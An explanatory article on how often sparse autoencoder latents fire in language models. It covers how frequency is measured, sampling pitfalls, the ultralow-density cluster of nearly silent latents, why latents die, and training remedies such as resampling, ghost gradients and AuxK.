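# How often sparse autoencoder latents fire in language models, and what the distribution of firing frequencies shows

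## What is a latent's firing frequency, and how is it measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that interpretability researchers train on a language model's internal activity. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. A latent "fires" on a token (a word or word fragment) when it is included in the sum for that token, and its firing frequency is the share of all tokens on which it fires. Within a single SAE, some latents fire on a third of all tokens, most fire on fewer than one in a thousand, and some never fire.

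Researchers first looked at firing frequencies to judge whether an SAE had worked. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a very small language model and found no single score that measured success, so they relied on several signs. The distribution of firing frequencies was one of the most useful. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents SAEs for the Llama-3.1-8B model, uses the distribution in the same way. It treats too many frequent latents as a sign of an uninterpretable dictionary, and too many silent ones as a sign that training enforced too much sparsity.

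### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this list has 768 entries. The vector encodes what the model has computed about the token and the text before it, such as the language of the text or whether a quotation is still open. A single entry rarely corresponds to just one such property. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

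A widely held explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than its activation vector has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in miniature. They trained a network to compress five inputs into two numbers and then recover all five. When the inputs were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When the inputs were mostly zero, it stored more than two, in directions that overlapped. Overlap has a cost, because one active feature then looks like faint activity in its neighbors. But the cost is small if the neighbors are seldom active together. Two independent features that are each active on one token in a thousand coincide on only one token in a million. So the argument for superposition already assumes that most features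 are rare. (Elhage and colleagues were frank that they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.)

An SAE is an attempt to list the superposed features. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns an activation vector x into one number for each of N latents:

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Each row of the matrix E is the encoder direction of one latent, b and c are learned offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

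x̂ = D f(x) + b

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent and has length one. The reconstruction is therefore b plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over billions of activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the L1 penalty, λ times the total activation, which drives most activations to exactly zero. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. N is usually much larger than the dimension of x. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and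 colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero.

The SAE's training loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from little activation and makes no reference to features. A latent is a hidden unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the language model itself represents. Whether a given latent matches a feature is an empirical question. The literature often blurs the two terms. Bricken and colleagues call their latents "features", and a primer in the position paper *Position* (2025) uses "feature", "neuron" and "activation" interchangeably. "Feature" is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large model would give a neuron of its own. Firing frequency is a property of latents, so reading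 it as the frequency of a feature assumes that the latent matches the feature.

### The definition and its two plots

To measure firing frequencies, researchers run the language model over a sample of T tokens, pass the activation vectors through the SAE and count. For latent i,

pᵢ = (number of tokens on which fᵢ is above zero) / T

Many papers call a latent's firing frequency its density. In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, it was typically between one in a thousand and one in a million. Nearly all of those latents would appear at zero on a linear axis, so both of the usual plots use a logarithmic scale.

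A log-frequency histogram groups latents into bins by the logarithm of their firing frequency and counts the latents in each bin. It makes it easy to see where most latents lie and whether they form separate groups. Many of the histograms in *Towards Monosemanticity* have two humps, including an "ultralow-density cluster" of latents that almost never fire. Gao and colleagues found a single, roughly bell-shaped hump.

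The rank-frequency curve ranks the latents from most to least frequent and plots frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. It shows the few very frequent latents more clearly than a histogram, which squeezes them into a thin right-hand tail. It is also the natural plot for testing Zipf's law, under which the item of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r, because that relationship appears as a straight line with a slope of −1.

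The histogram and the rank-frequency curve contain the same information. A latent's rank is the number of latents that fire at least as often, so the curve is the histogram added up from the right. The two plots can still give quite different impressions. If Zipf's law held exactly, the histogram would have no hump, since each tenfold step down in frequency would contain ten times as many latents as the step above. A histogram with a hump therefore implies that the rank-frequency curve bends downward somewhere, even if its upper part looks straight. Because zero has no logarithm, neither plot shows latents that never fired, and they go uncounted unless the researcher reports their number separately.

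### Why the frequencies sum to L0

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Imagine a table with a row for every token and a column for every latent, with a 1 wherever the latent fired and a 0 elsewhere. The 1s in a column, divided by T, give that latent's frequency. The 1s in a row give the number of latents active on that token, and the average over rows is L0. The table has the same total whichever way one adds it up, so

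p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = L0

and the mean frequency is L0/N. An SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32 has a mean of 32/32,768, or one token in 1,024. The proof needs no assumption about the model, the text or how firings depend on one another.

In a TopK SAE, L0 is k, so choosing k and the number of latents, N, sets the mean firing frequency at k/N before the SAE is trained. *Llama Scope* reports that the histograms of wider SAEs shift toward lower frequencies and attributes this to having more latents while k stays at 50.

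The rule also limits how many latents can fire often. If L0 is 32, no more than 320 latents can fire on over 10% of tokens, because 320 frequencies of 10% already add up to 32. Frequent latents also raise the mean far above the median. For example, if the logarithms of the frequencies followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the mean would be about 14 times the median. In the SAE with a mean of one in 1,024, the median latent would then fire about once in 14,500 tokens.

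Latents that stop firing, called dead latents, lower the mean. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could become dead when training included no measures to prevent it. When 90% are dead, the living latents fire on average ten times as often as L0/N.

### What a finite sample misses

If a latent fires on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens, the probability that it never fires in a sample of T tokens is (1 − p)^T, which is very close to exp(−pT) when p is small. For latents that fire on average once in ten million tokens, a sample of ten million tokens makes pT equal to 1, so about 37% of them, or exp(−1), would appear dead even though they work normally.

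There is no standard number of tokens that a latent must go without firing to count as dead. Gao and colleagues use ten million. Bricken and colleagues, who periodically reset dead latents during training, looked back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens. *Llama Scope* calls a latent inactive after only 100,000. The table gives the chance that a healthy latent would be classed as dead or inactive under each threshold, if its firings are independent.

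| Length of silence | Fires once in 100,000 tokens | Once in a million | Once in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens (*Llama Scope*) | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 million tokens (Gao and colleagues) | under 0.001% | 0.005% | 37% |
| About 100 million tokens (Bricken and colleagues) | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.004% |

So dead-latent percentages from different papers are often not comparable. *Llama Scope* regards about 10% inactive latents as satisfactory, and Gao and colleagues report 7% dead in their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. *Llama Scope* acknowledges that its 10% includes latents that fire very rarely, and many of those would count as alive under the longer test.

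Frequency estimates are noisy for latents that rarely fire. A latent with true frequency p is expected to fire pT times in T tokens, with a relative error of about 1/√(pT). Gao and colleagues drew their histogram from 15 million tokens. In a sample of that size, a latent with a true frequency of one in a million should fire about 15 ± 4 times. At one in ten million, the expected count is 1.5, and 22% of such latents would not fire at all, so the left edge of the histogram is unreliable. Gao and colleagues also caution that their training applies an extra loss to any latent that has not fired for ten million tokens, which makes one in ten million something like a minimum frequency.

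These problems don't affect latents that fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. For the SAEs trained specially for the study, it counts firings over 100 million tokens of web text, so the frequency of each such latent is based on at least ten million firings.

### Clustered firings

The formula exp(−pT) assumes that firings are independent, but words in real text do not occur independently. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (*Beyond word frequency*, 2009) studied an archive of about 200 million words from an online discussion group about evolution, in which "theory" and "also" each occur about once in 820 words. "Also" is spread fairly evenly, while "theory" comes in bursts separated by long gaps. Their fitted curves imply that a gap of more than ten times the average length follows 1.4% of the occurrences of "theory"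 and 0.05% of those of "also", compared with 0.005% if the words were placed at random. They point out that an estimate of the frequency of "theory" from a small sample therefore depends heavily on where the sample comes from.

SAE latents also fire in clusters. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how many consecutive tokens a latent stays active for each time it fires, in five open language models. The typical run gets longer in deeper layers, although it levels off or dips slightly towards the end of the network. Latents that fire more often have longer runs by chance alone, so they also shuffled the token positions within each text, which preserves every latent's firing frequency but destroys the order. After shuffling, most of the growth with depth disappeared. Two latents with the same firing frequency can therefore differ considerably in how clustered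 their firings are.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the activation vector keeps an unusually large component along a latent's decoder direction after the latent has fired. This component faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts stitched together from sentences of different documents. This is indirect evidence about firing, since the component can stay large without the latent firing again. The rate of fading varied widely between latents, which suggests that no single correction for clustering would work for all of them.

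If a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens, in bunches of m, then T tokens contain about pT/m bunches. The chance that it never fires in those tokens is about exp(−pT/m), compared with exp(−pT) if its firings were independent. For example, if a latent fires once in a million tokens overall, but 20 times in each document where it fires at all, its chance of staying silent through ten million tokens is about 61% rather than 0.005%. It would then be wrongly counted as dead more often than not.

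The obvious remedy is to sample a few tokens from each of many documents. Bricken and colleagues sampled similarly for their latent visualizations, taking only ten tokens from each passage of text. Ten million tokens from a million passages give a much more precise frequency for a rare, bursty latent than ten million from a few thousand long documents, so the number of tokens alone is a poor guide to precision. Compilers of frequency dictionaries have long faced the same problem with words. They commonly multiply raw counts by a measure of how evenly a word is spread, but *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) objects that this applies a uniform correction to bursts that are specific to particular texts.

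### The choice of corpus, and weak activations

A latent's firing frequency depends on the corpus used to measure it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, computes a separate frequency for each latent on each language's text. A latent's overall frequency on a mixed corpus is the average of its per-language frequencies, weighted by each language's share of the tokens.

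Bricken and colleagues closely examined a latent that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The latent therefore fires on at most 0.16% of tokens. A corpus with ten times as much Arabic would raise its frequency about eightfold, with no change to the model or the SAE. Passage length can also affect firing frequency. Gao and colleagues fed their models passages of 64 tokens, and the two most frequent latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs depended on position, with one firing increasingly often towards the end of a passage and the other towards the beginning.

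The definition also sets the threshold at zero, so it counts even faint activations, which are often the least meaningful. When the Arabic latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. A higher threshold would give a lower frequency and make the latent look much more specific to Arabic.

Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a more extreme case in GPT-2 small, a latent that fires on about 30% of tokens but activates strongly only on the first token of a passage. First tokens make up just 1.6% of all tokens when passages are 64 tokens long. Nearly all of the latent's activations are therefore much weaker ones at other positions, which they could not interpret and suspect are interference. TopK removes many weak activations, so "above zero" is a stricter test in a TopK SAE than in one with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Gao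 and colleagues also computed the average squared activation, which takes strength into account. On a log scale, its distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve they found for frequency.

### Three candidate explanations

If firing frequencies are measured well, on a large and varied sample, there are three possible explanations for their distribution, and more than one can be true.

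The distribution of firing frequencies may reflect how often the model's own features occur. Bricken and colleagues hypothesize that language models contain many features with widely varying frequencies, and that an SAE finds the rarer ones only with more data and more latents. If they are right, a histogram of latents leaves out some of the features the model represents.

The statistics of text might also be enough to explain the distribution of firing frequencies. Words and topics have very unequal frequencies, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, uses a Zipf-like distribution by default on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. Activation vectors are computed from text, so a dictionary fitted to them could inherit this inequality even if the model had learned nothing of interest. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge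 that an SAE is trained only on activations and could in theory pick up structure in the data that plays no part in how the network works. In response, they showed for individual latents that removing the latent changes the model's predictions in the expected way. This is good evidence that those latents matter to the model, but it does not explain why their frequencies are distributed as they are.

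Finally, firing frequencies also depend on how the SAE was trained. The sum rule shows that L0 and N determine the mean, and training may also affect the shape of the distribution around it. *SynthSAEBench* notes that very rare features are hard for an SAE to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss, so an SAE could distort the frequencies of real features. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their ultralow-density cluster was an artifact of training.

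The Arabic latent shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of the data, the model and the SAE on firing frequency. The latent is rare partly because Arabic script is rare in the data. The model also uses it, since removing it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. But a different latent fires on the Arabic prefix "al-", and another fires on the first half of an Arabic character that the tokenizer has split in two. An SAE that divided Arabic text among its latents differently would have given this latent a different frequency, on the same text and in the same model.

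## What was the cluster of almost silent latents in early sparse autoencoders?

In many of the histograms that Bricken and colleagues published, the ultralow-density cluster forms a second hump far to the left of the main one. Its latents fire only about once in millions of tokens. Most later evidence suggests that the cluster results from how the SAEs were trained rather than from very rare features in the language model, although one odd property of the cluster does seem to come from the model.

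### Two humps in one histogram

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer. Ideally, they thought, every latent would end up either meaningful or completely dead, but many were neither. For an SAE labeled A/16, the histogram of firing frequencies has one peak near 10⁻⁷, or one firing in ten million tokens, and another near 10⁻⁵, which they suspected might itself be two peaks, near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. They reported informally that almost all the latents in the higher-frequency group were interpretable, while almost none were in the lower-frequency group, the ultralow-density cluster.

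Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at A/1, an SAE with 4,096 latents. In A/1, 168 latents never fired in 100 million tokens. Another 292, or 7%, fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. They left both groups out of their later analyses, so their interpretability scores for the typical latent cover only the remaining 89%.

In small experiments, frequency alone often separated the two groups perfectly. In SAEs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty, the groups often overlapped, and telling them apart also required the latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder direction e and decoder direction d. The bias is the offset c in the encoder formula, and a large negative bias keeps the latent silent more of the time.

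The dot product e·d shows whether a latent responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Suppose the activation vector is b + a·d, so that only the latent's decoder direction is present, with strength a. The latent's activation is then ReLU(a(e·d) + c). If e·d is close to 1 and the bias c is small, the activation is about a, and the decoder rebuilds the vector correctly. If e·d is close to 0, the latent hardly responds to its decoder direction, so when it fires, it adds a direction that has little to do with what made it fire.

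A commenter on Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) reported that in the resulting plot, the dot products of ordinary latents are tightly concentrated near 1, while those of the rare latents are spread widely and roughly evenly around 0. The rare latents also have large negative biases.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the cluster was an artifact of training, but they had no decisive experiment to show this and said they were still looking for its source. They had noticed that longer training killed more of the cluster, which would be unexpected if its latents had found rare but real features. They regarded these latents as dead in practice, even though a count of dead latents would miss them. Their procedure for restarting dead latents also missed them, because a latent that fires once in ten million tokens would fire about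 ten times in the 100-million-token window it checked.

### Nanda's replication

Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the original team, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on a different one-layer model, which had 2,048 neurons. The distribution of firing frequencies again had two humps. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, though none were completely dead. These rare latents did not seem interpretable.

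This cluster was much larger than the one in A/1, and its latents fired far more often. By the end of training, most of them fired on between one token in 32,000 and one in 10,000, which is more often than the ordinary latents at the 10⁻⁵ peak of A/16. So this kind of cluster has no characteristic frequency, and a cutoff taken from one SAE would misclassify latents in another. The two clusters count as the same phenomenon because both form a separate hump of latents that make no sense to a human reader.

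Nanda was unsure why his cluster was so much larger, but suspected his simpler way of restarting rare latents, which gave them new random weights. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023) provides some indirect support for this. It compared random restarts with a version of the original procedure on the same language model, and found that random restarts gave clearly worse SAEs. But it measured reconstruction quality and L0, not the size of the cluster.

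The most surprising result was that almost all the rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction. Nanda compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For 97.5% of the rare latents, the encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. In effect they were all detecting the same thing, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely.

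This behavior barely shows in L0, the average number of latents active on a token, because about 9,800 latents firing at those rates add only 0.3 to 1 to it. Since these latents tend to fire together, that small contribution can come from thousands of them firing on a few tokens and none firing on a great many others.

The cluster contributed little to the reconstruction. Nanda measured how much of the damage from deleting the layer's output is avoided by substituting the SAE's reconstruction. He found that removing the rare latents, which made up 60% of the dictionary, lowered this score only from 92% to 91%.

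He then trained a second SAE from a different random seed. Its cluster had almost the same shared encoder direction as the first, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the match was not a coincidence. Nanda took it as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the transformer, but he could not find out what. The texts that activated the direction most strongly had no obvious theme. The direction was not concentrated on a few neurons, and it seemed unrelated to the average activation.

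Finally, he tried to get rid of the cluster by forcing the encoder to stay at right angles to the shared direction throughout training. A new cluster formed around a different direction. This is hard to square with the idea that the latents were there to detect one particular rare feature. It suggests that something in training produces the cluster and will use another direction if the first is unavailable. (Nanda also reported a bug that let the lengths of the decoder directions vary, which he thought might have affected his results.)

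### Were these latents on their way to dying?

The same commenter proposed that the rare latents were still in the process of dying. A latent's weights receive a training signal only when it fires. If the latent does nothing useful, the L1 penalty makes it fire less often, so it receives fewer signals and dies more and more slowly. In Bricken and colleagues' setup, a latent that fires once in ten million tokens receives a signal about once in 1,200 training steps, and fires about 800 times over the whole run of 8 billion vectors.

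The hypothesis also explains much of what Nanda found. A latent that is best off never firing should move toward the encoder direction w that minimizes

average over tokens of ReLU(w·x + c)

This amounts to finding a flat boundary with nearly all the activation vectors on the side where the latent doesn't fire. The problem is the same for every useless latent, so their boundaries should be similar. The few tokens on the other side need not have anything in common, which would explain why nobody could interpret the firings. There may be several such boundaries, so if one direction were forbidden, the latents would move to another. There is no reason to expect the decoder directions to be similar, because the signals that train them are different.

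If the hypothesis is right, though, the latents should become steadily rarer and never settle at a stable frequency. In Nanda's run, the rare latents instead began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion tokens of training. Every 120 million tokens, he had been restarting each latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. The rare latents rose above this cutoff, so he no longer restarted them, and their frequencies were still rising when training ended at 2 billion tokens.

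This counts against steady decline, but the run was a poor test of it. For most of training, Nanda kept restarting any latent that became rare enough, so none of those had long to die. His run was also only a quarter as long as that of Bricken and colleagues, who saw more of the cluster die with longer training, so the rise could have been temporary. The commenter suggested exempting a random subset of rare latents from restarts and tracking their frequencies, which would have been a much better test. Nanda found the argument persuasive overall, particularly its explanation of the shared direction.

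I think the hypothesis should be split into two claims. Everything Nanda measured fits the claim that these latents did nothing useful, but the end of his training run does not fit the claim that each was firing steadily less often and would eventually stop.

### Where the shared direction came from

Some of the original researchers, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan, returned to the problem in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes. They reported that most latents in very wide SAEs had ended up in the cluster, a serious obstacle to building larger dictionaries. They also believed they had identified the shared direction. The rare latents have almost all their encoder weight on a small number of neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. Ordinary latents have similar weights on these neurons, but also have large weights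 on others.

Their explanation starts with latents that never learn a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a latent fires, training pushes its activation down, and its weights on most neurons shrink toward zero. Its weights on weakly active neurons do not, because the encoder subtracts the offset b from every activation vector. If neuron j is almost silent, xⱼ is close to 0, and the encoder receives about −bⱼ on every token. The latent's weight eⱼ on that neuron then adds a roughly constant −eⱼbⱼ to the latent's input. If eⱼ has the same sign as bⱼ, this constant acts as an additional negative bias, so training that reduces the latent's activation moves eⱼ in the direction of bⱼ. Since b is the same for all latents, they all move the same way.

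This would explain why Nanda's result was the same for both seeds. Which neurons are weakly active depends on the transformer, so two SAEs trained on the same transformer should find the same direction. SAE training then causes many latents to align with it. The account could also explain why the commenter found that the rare latents in Nanda's SAE did not have especially negative biases, unlike those of Bricken and colleagues. If the weights of Nanda's rare latents already acted as a negative bias, a separate one would have been unnecessary.

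It may even be compatible with the upward drift. Because the rare latents share an encoder direction, a small change in b along that direction would raise or lower the input to all of them without any change in their own weights, so the whole cluster could become more active together. Neither Nanda nor Anthropic tested this possibility.

Anthropic describes a small number of neurons, which fits less well with Nanda's report that the direction was not concentrated on a few. The two groups studied different models with different activation functions, so both could be right. Anthropic also asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and its account of how training produces the pattern is a hypothesis. Still, it explains more of the evidence than any alternative I know of. It led the three researchers to conclude that the cluster was just the result of the L1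 penalty killing latents before they became useful.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, later found similar geometry in latents that never fire. They split a latent's input into a constant part, set by the average activation vector, and a part that varies with the token. If the constant part is negative enough, no token can make the latent fire. In their account, random initial weights put latents in this position, whereas in Anthropic's account training moves them there. Their remedy is to subtract the average activation beforehand. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, in which the subtracted offset b causes the problem. Because b is learned and also serves as the decoder's bias, it need not cancel the average exactly, and in both accounts the problem comes from whatever constant is left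 over.

### The link to Huben's two kinds of latents

Bricken and colleagues suspected that the cluster might partly explain an earlier finding by Robert Huben. In *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023), Huben compared SAEs of different widths trained on 128 neurons of a small six-layer model. For each latent in one dictionary, he recorded the cosine similarity to the most similar direction in a larger dictionary. The scores formed two groups, one near 1, where latents had an almost exact counterpart in the larger dictionary, and one near 0.3, where they had none.

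A score of 0.3 is about what chance would produce. In 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the largest of 8,192 such values should be around 0.33. Huben generated random dictionaries and found that their scores closely matched those of the low group. He suggested that the latents might be dead, might be fitting noise, or might be meaningful but missing from the larger dictionary. He had no evidence to decide between these explanations.

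Later results make the suspected link between the ultralow-density cluster and Huben's low group plausible. Templeton and colleagues describe the cluster's decoder directions as indistinguishable from random, so comparing decoder directions would put its latents in the low group. Comparing encoder directions would instead make them look reproducible, because the direction they share recurs almost exactly from one seed to the next.

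Huben's data on width also fit Anthropic's report that the cluster made up most of the latents in its widest SAEs. More than 90% of the latents in Huben's 256-latent dictionary had a close counterpart, but fewer than 25% did in the 4,096-latent one. The number of latents with a counterpart still rose with width, but the number without one rose faster.

But Huben did not report firing frequencies, so we cannot tell from his data whether his low group and the ultralow-density cluster contain the same kind of latent. Completely dead latents could also keep roughly random directions and would look the same in his comparison. Bricken and colleagues wrote "partially explain", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

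### What became of the cluster

By mid-2024, some prominent histograms, including the one from Gao and colleagues, lacked the second hump. Their TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so the hump's absence is expected if that penalty created the cluster.

Another likely reason is that newer methods for reviving dead latents acted much sooner. The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced an extra training signal for latents that had been silent for two million tokens. Assuming independent firings, a latent that fires once in ten million tokens has about an 82% chance of being silent for that long. The chance is 37% for the threshold used by Gao and colleagues, and almost zero for the much longer threshold used by Bricken and colleagues. The later methods could therefore move latents away from firing frequencies around 10⁻⁷, where the original procedure had left them alone.

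Anthropic also changed its training setup. The April issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an encoder that no longer subtracts b, which removes the constant input that supposedly gave the rare latents their shared direction. The team reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, meaning they had not fired for ten million samples. If a cluster with a firing frequency of 10⁻⁷ remained, about 37% of its latents would count as dead, so it could contain at most about 2.7% of the dictionary. A cluster that fires more often, like Nanda's, could be larger, because fewer of its latents would count as dead.

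According to the same note, the 2023 setup often produced many dead or nearly identical latents at large widths. But the team made several changes at once, including changing the form of the L1 penalty and phasing it in early in training, and did not test every change separately. The results therefore don't show that the new encoder alone caused the improvement.

An L1 penalty is evidently not enough by itself to produce the cluster. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) presents SAEs that had an L1 penalty and a subtracted offset, but it describes no separate hump of rare latents. It warns only of dead latents and latents that fire too often. A bug kept its method for reviving dead latents from working as intended, so revival is not an obvious explanation for the missing hump.

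These SAEs were trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, whereas Bricken and colleagues and Nanda had trained theirs on neuron activations. Nanda later trained SAEs on a two-layer model, using the layer's output instead of its neuron activations, and found fairly few ultralow-frequency latents, though some were completely dead. He mentioned the change of training data as a possible reason. That explanation would make sense if the shared direction came from weakly active neurons, since neither the residual stream nor a layer's output is a list of neuron activations. But he had also changed the model, so a clean test would require training SAEs on both kinds of data from the same layer.

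## Why do some latents stop firing altogether?

A latent that never fires receives no training signal of its own, so a latent that stops firing tends not to start again. The share of these dead latents in published SAEs ranges from zero to more than 95%. Most of the evidence suggests that latents die because of how researchers train SAEs and the statistics of the activation vectors, and very little suggests that they die because the model has no more features to find.

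### How a latent gets stuck

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Consider latent i in an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Its input is eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ, where eᵢ is its encoder direction and cᵢ its bias, and it fires when this input is positive. On a token where it fires, the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation is

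λ − 2dᵢ·(x − x̂)

Here dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, and x − x̂ is the part of the activation vector that the SAE did not reconstruct. If this error points strongly enough along dᵢ, the gradient is negative and training makes the latent respond more strongly to similar tokens. Otherwise the penalty λ outweighs the error term and training weakens the response.

On a token where the latent does not fire, a small change to eᵢ or cᵢ leaves its activation at zero, so both have zero gradient. The gradient for dᵢ is also zero, because the decoder multiplies dᵢ by the activation. A latent that stops firing on every token therefore keeps the weights it had when it stopped, even if slightly different weights would make it useful.

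A dead latent can still revive by accident, because all latents share the offset b, and each change to b shifts every latent's input. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also stop firing because others always rank above it, and it will fire again if their activations shrink enough.

Latents that fire rarely are especially likely to die, because few batches contain a token that can train them. They learn slowly, and if one bad update silences a latent on the few tokens it responds to, no later batch will correct the mistake. Wider dictionaries make this worse. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training on GPT-2 small grows roughly as N^0.6, so with k fixed, an average latent in a dictionary ten times wider would fire about 40% as many times over the whole run.

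### What makes death more likely

Bricken and colleagues report that more latents died when the learning rate was high, the batches were small, the data was repetitive or the training was very long. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected how many died.

Simon and colleagues describe one way that Adam, the usual optimizer, can make latents stop firing. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This average decays toward zero while a latent is inactive, so the next gradient produces an unusually large update that can stop the latent from firing again. With Adam's standard settings, a single gradient after many thousands of inactive steps moves a weight about 32 times as far, in total, as one ordinary step under a steady gradient. This may partly explain why small batches are harmful, since they make latents go more steps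 without firing. Simon and colleagues point to earlier work in which SparseAdam, a variant that updates its averages only for latents with a nonzero gradient, substantially reduced the number of latents that died this way.

A strong L1 penalty kills latents more directly, by suppressing them before they learn a useful direction. Simon and colleagues tested this on activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, with SAEs that had no dead latents at the start. Under the strongest of four penalties, about 80% of the latents died. Anthropic's April 2024 training recipe starts the penalty at zero and raises it to full strength over the first 5% of training, which should give latents more time to learn a useful direction.

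The evidence on whether a high learning rate kills latents is less clear. Simon and colleagues write that a high rate alone can kill over 90% of latents on artificial data, whether or not they first subtract the average activation. But elsewhere they report that when they subtracted the average, fewer than 6% of latents died at any rate they tried.

### Four remedies

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which gives dead latents new weights. At four points in the first 100,000 training steps, they looked for latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps. For each one, they drew an input at random, favoring inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly, and pointed the latent's encoder and decoder vectors toward it. They made the new encoder vector a fifth as long as the average for living latents, so that the latent would fire weakly at first and have little effect on the others. They set its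 bias to zero and cleared Adam's running averages.

This method worked better than assigning random new weights or not resampling at all, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. The last resampling came at step 100,000 of a million, so it could not revive latents that died later. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that more than half the latents in very large SAEs could easily be dead even with resampling.

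The same note introduced ghost gradients, which give dead latents a gradient at every step. The SAE runs a second time using only its dead latents, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. The exponential's output and slope are always positive, so even a latent with a negative input gets a gradient. An extra loss then trains the dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error. Anthropic scales the dead latents' combined output to half the size of that error, which tends to push their inputs upward until they fire normally.

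Ghost gradients often left no dead latents, but they roughly doubled the compute required. A month later, Anthropic reported that they helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. It had also found a bug that treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the results worse. By Anthropic's March 2024 update, other changes to training had made several of its earlier interventions unnecessary, and its April recipe used neither ghost gradients nor resampling.

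Tied initialization tries to prevent deaths instead of reversing them. Each latent starts with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, although training can later separate them. To see why this helps, suppose that a single latent fires with activation f and that the SAE has so far reconstructed only b. Adding the latent changes the squared error by

f² − 2f dᵢ·(x − b)

If eᵢ and dᵢ are the same unit vector and the bias is zero, then dᵢ·(x − b) equals f, and the error falls by f². If dᵢ is an unrelated random direction, the dot product averages zero, and the error rises by f² on average. An untied latent therefore initially makes the reconstruction worse, so training suppresses it.

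Gao and colleagues combined tied initialization with the AuxK loss, a cheaper relative of ghost gradients. AuxK applies to latents that have been silent for, typically, ten million tokens. On each token it takes the dead latents with the largest inputs, usually 512 of them, and uses them to form a prediction ê of the error e = x − x̂. The SAE then minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is usually 1/32. This adds only about 10% to the computing cost, because the SAE has already calculated the latents' inputs.

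### How well do tied initialization and AuxK work?

Gao and colleagues' figure of up to 90% dead latents without remedies comes from a test on GPT-2 small, using SAEs with about two million latents and k = 32. With one remedy or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the overall reduction to using both remedies together.

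Their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and used both remedies, finished with 7% dead. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier 90%, because this SAE was trained on GPT-4 and was eight times wider. Its training also stopped before it converged because the compute budget ran out. Dead latents in the GPT-2 test kept reviving as training went on, so a longer run might have left fewer than 7% dead.

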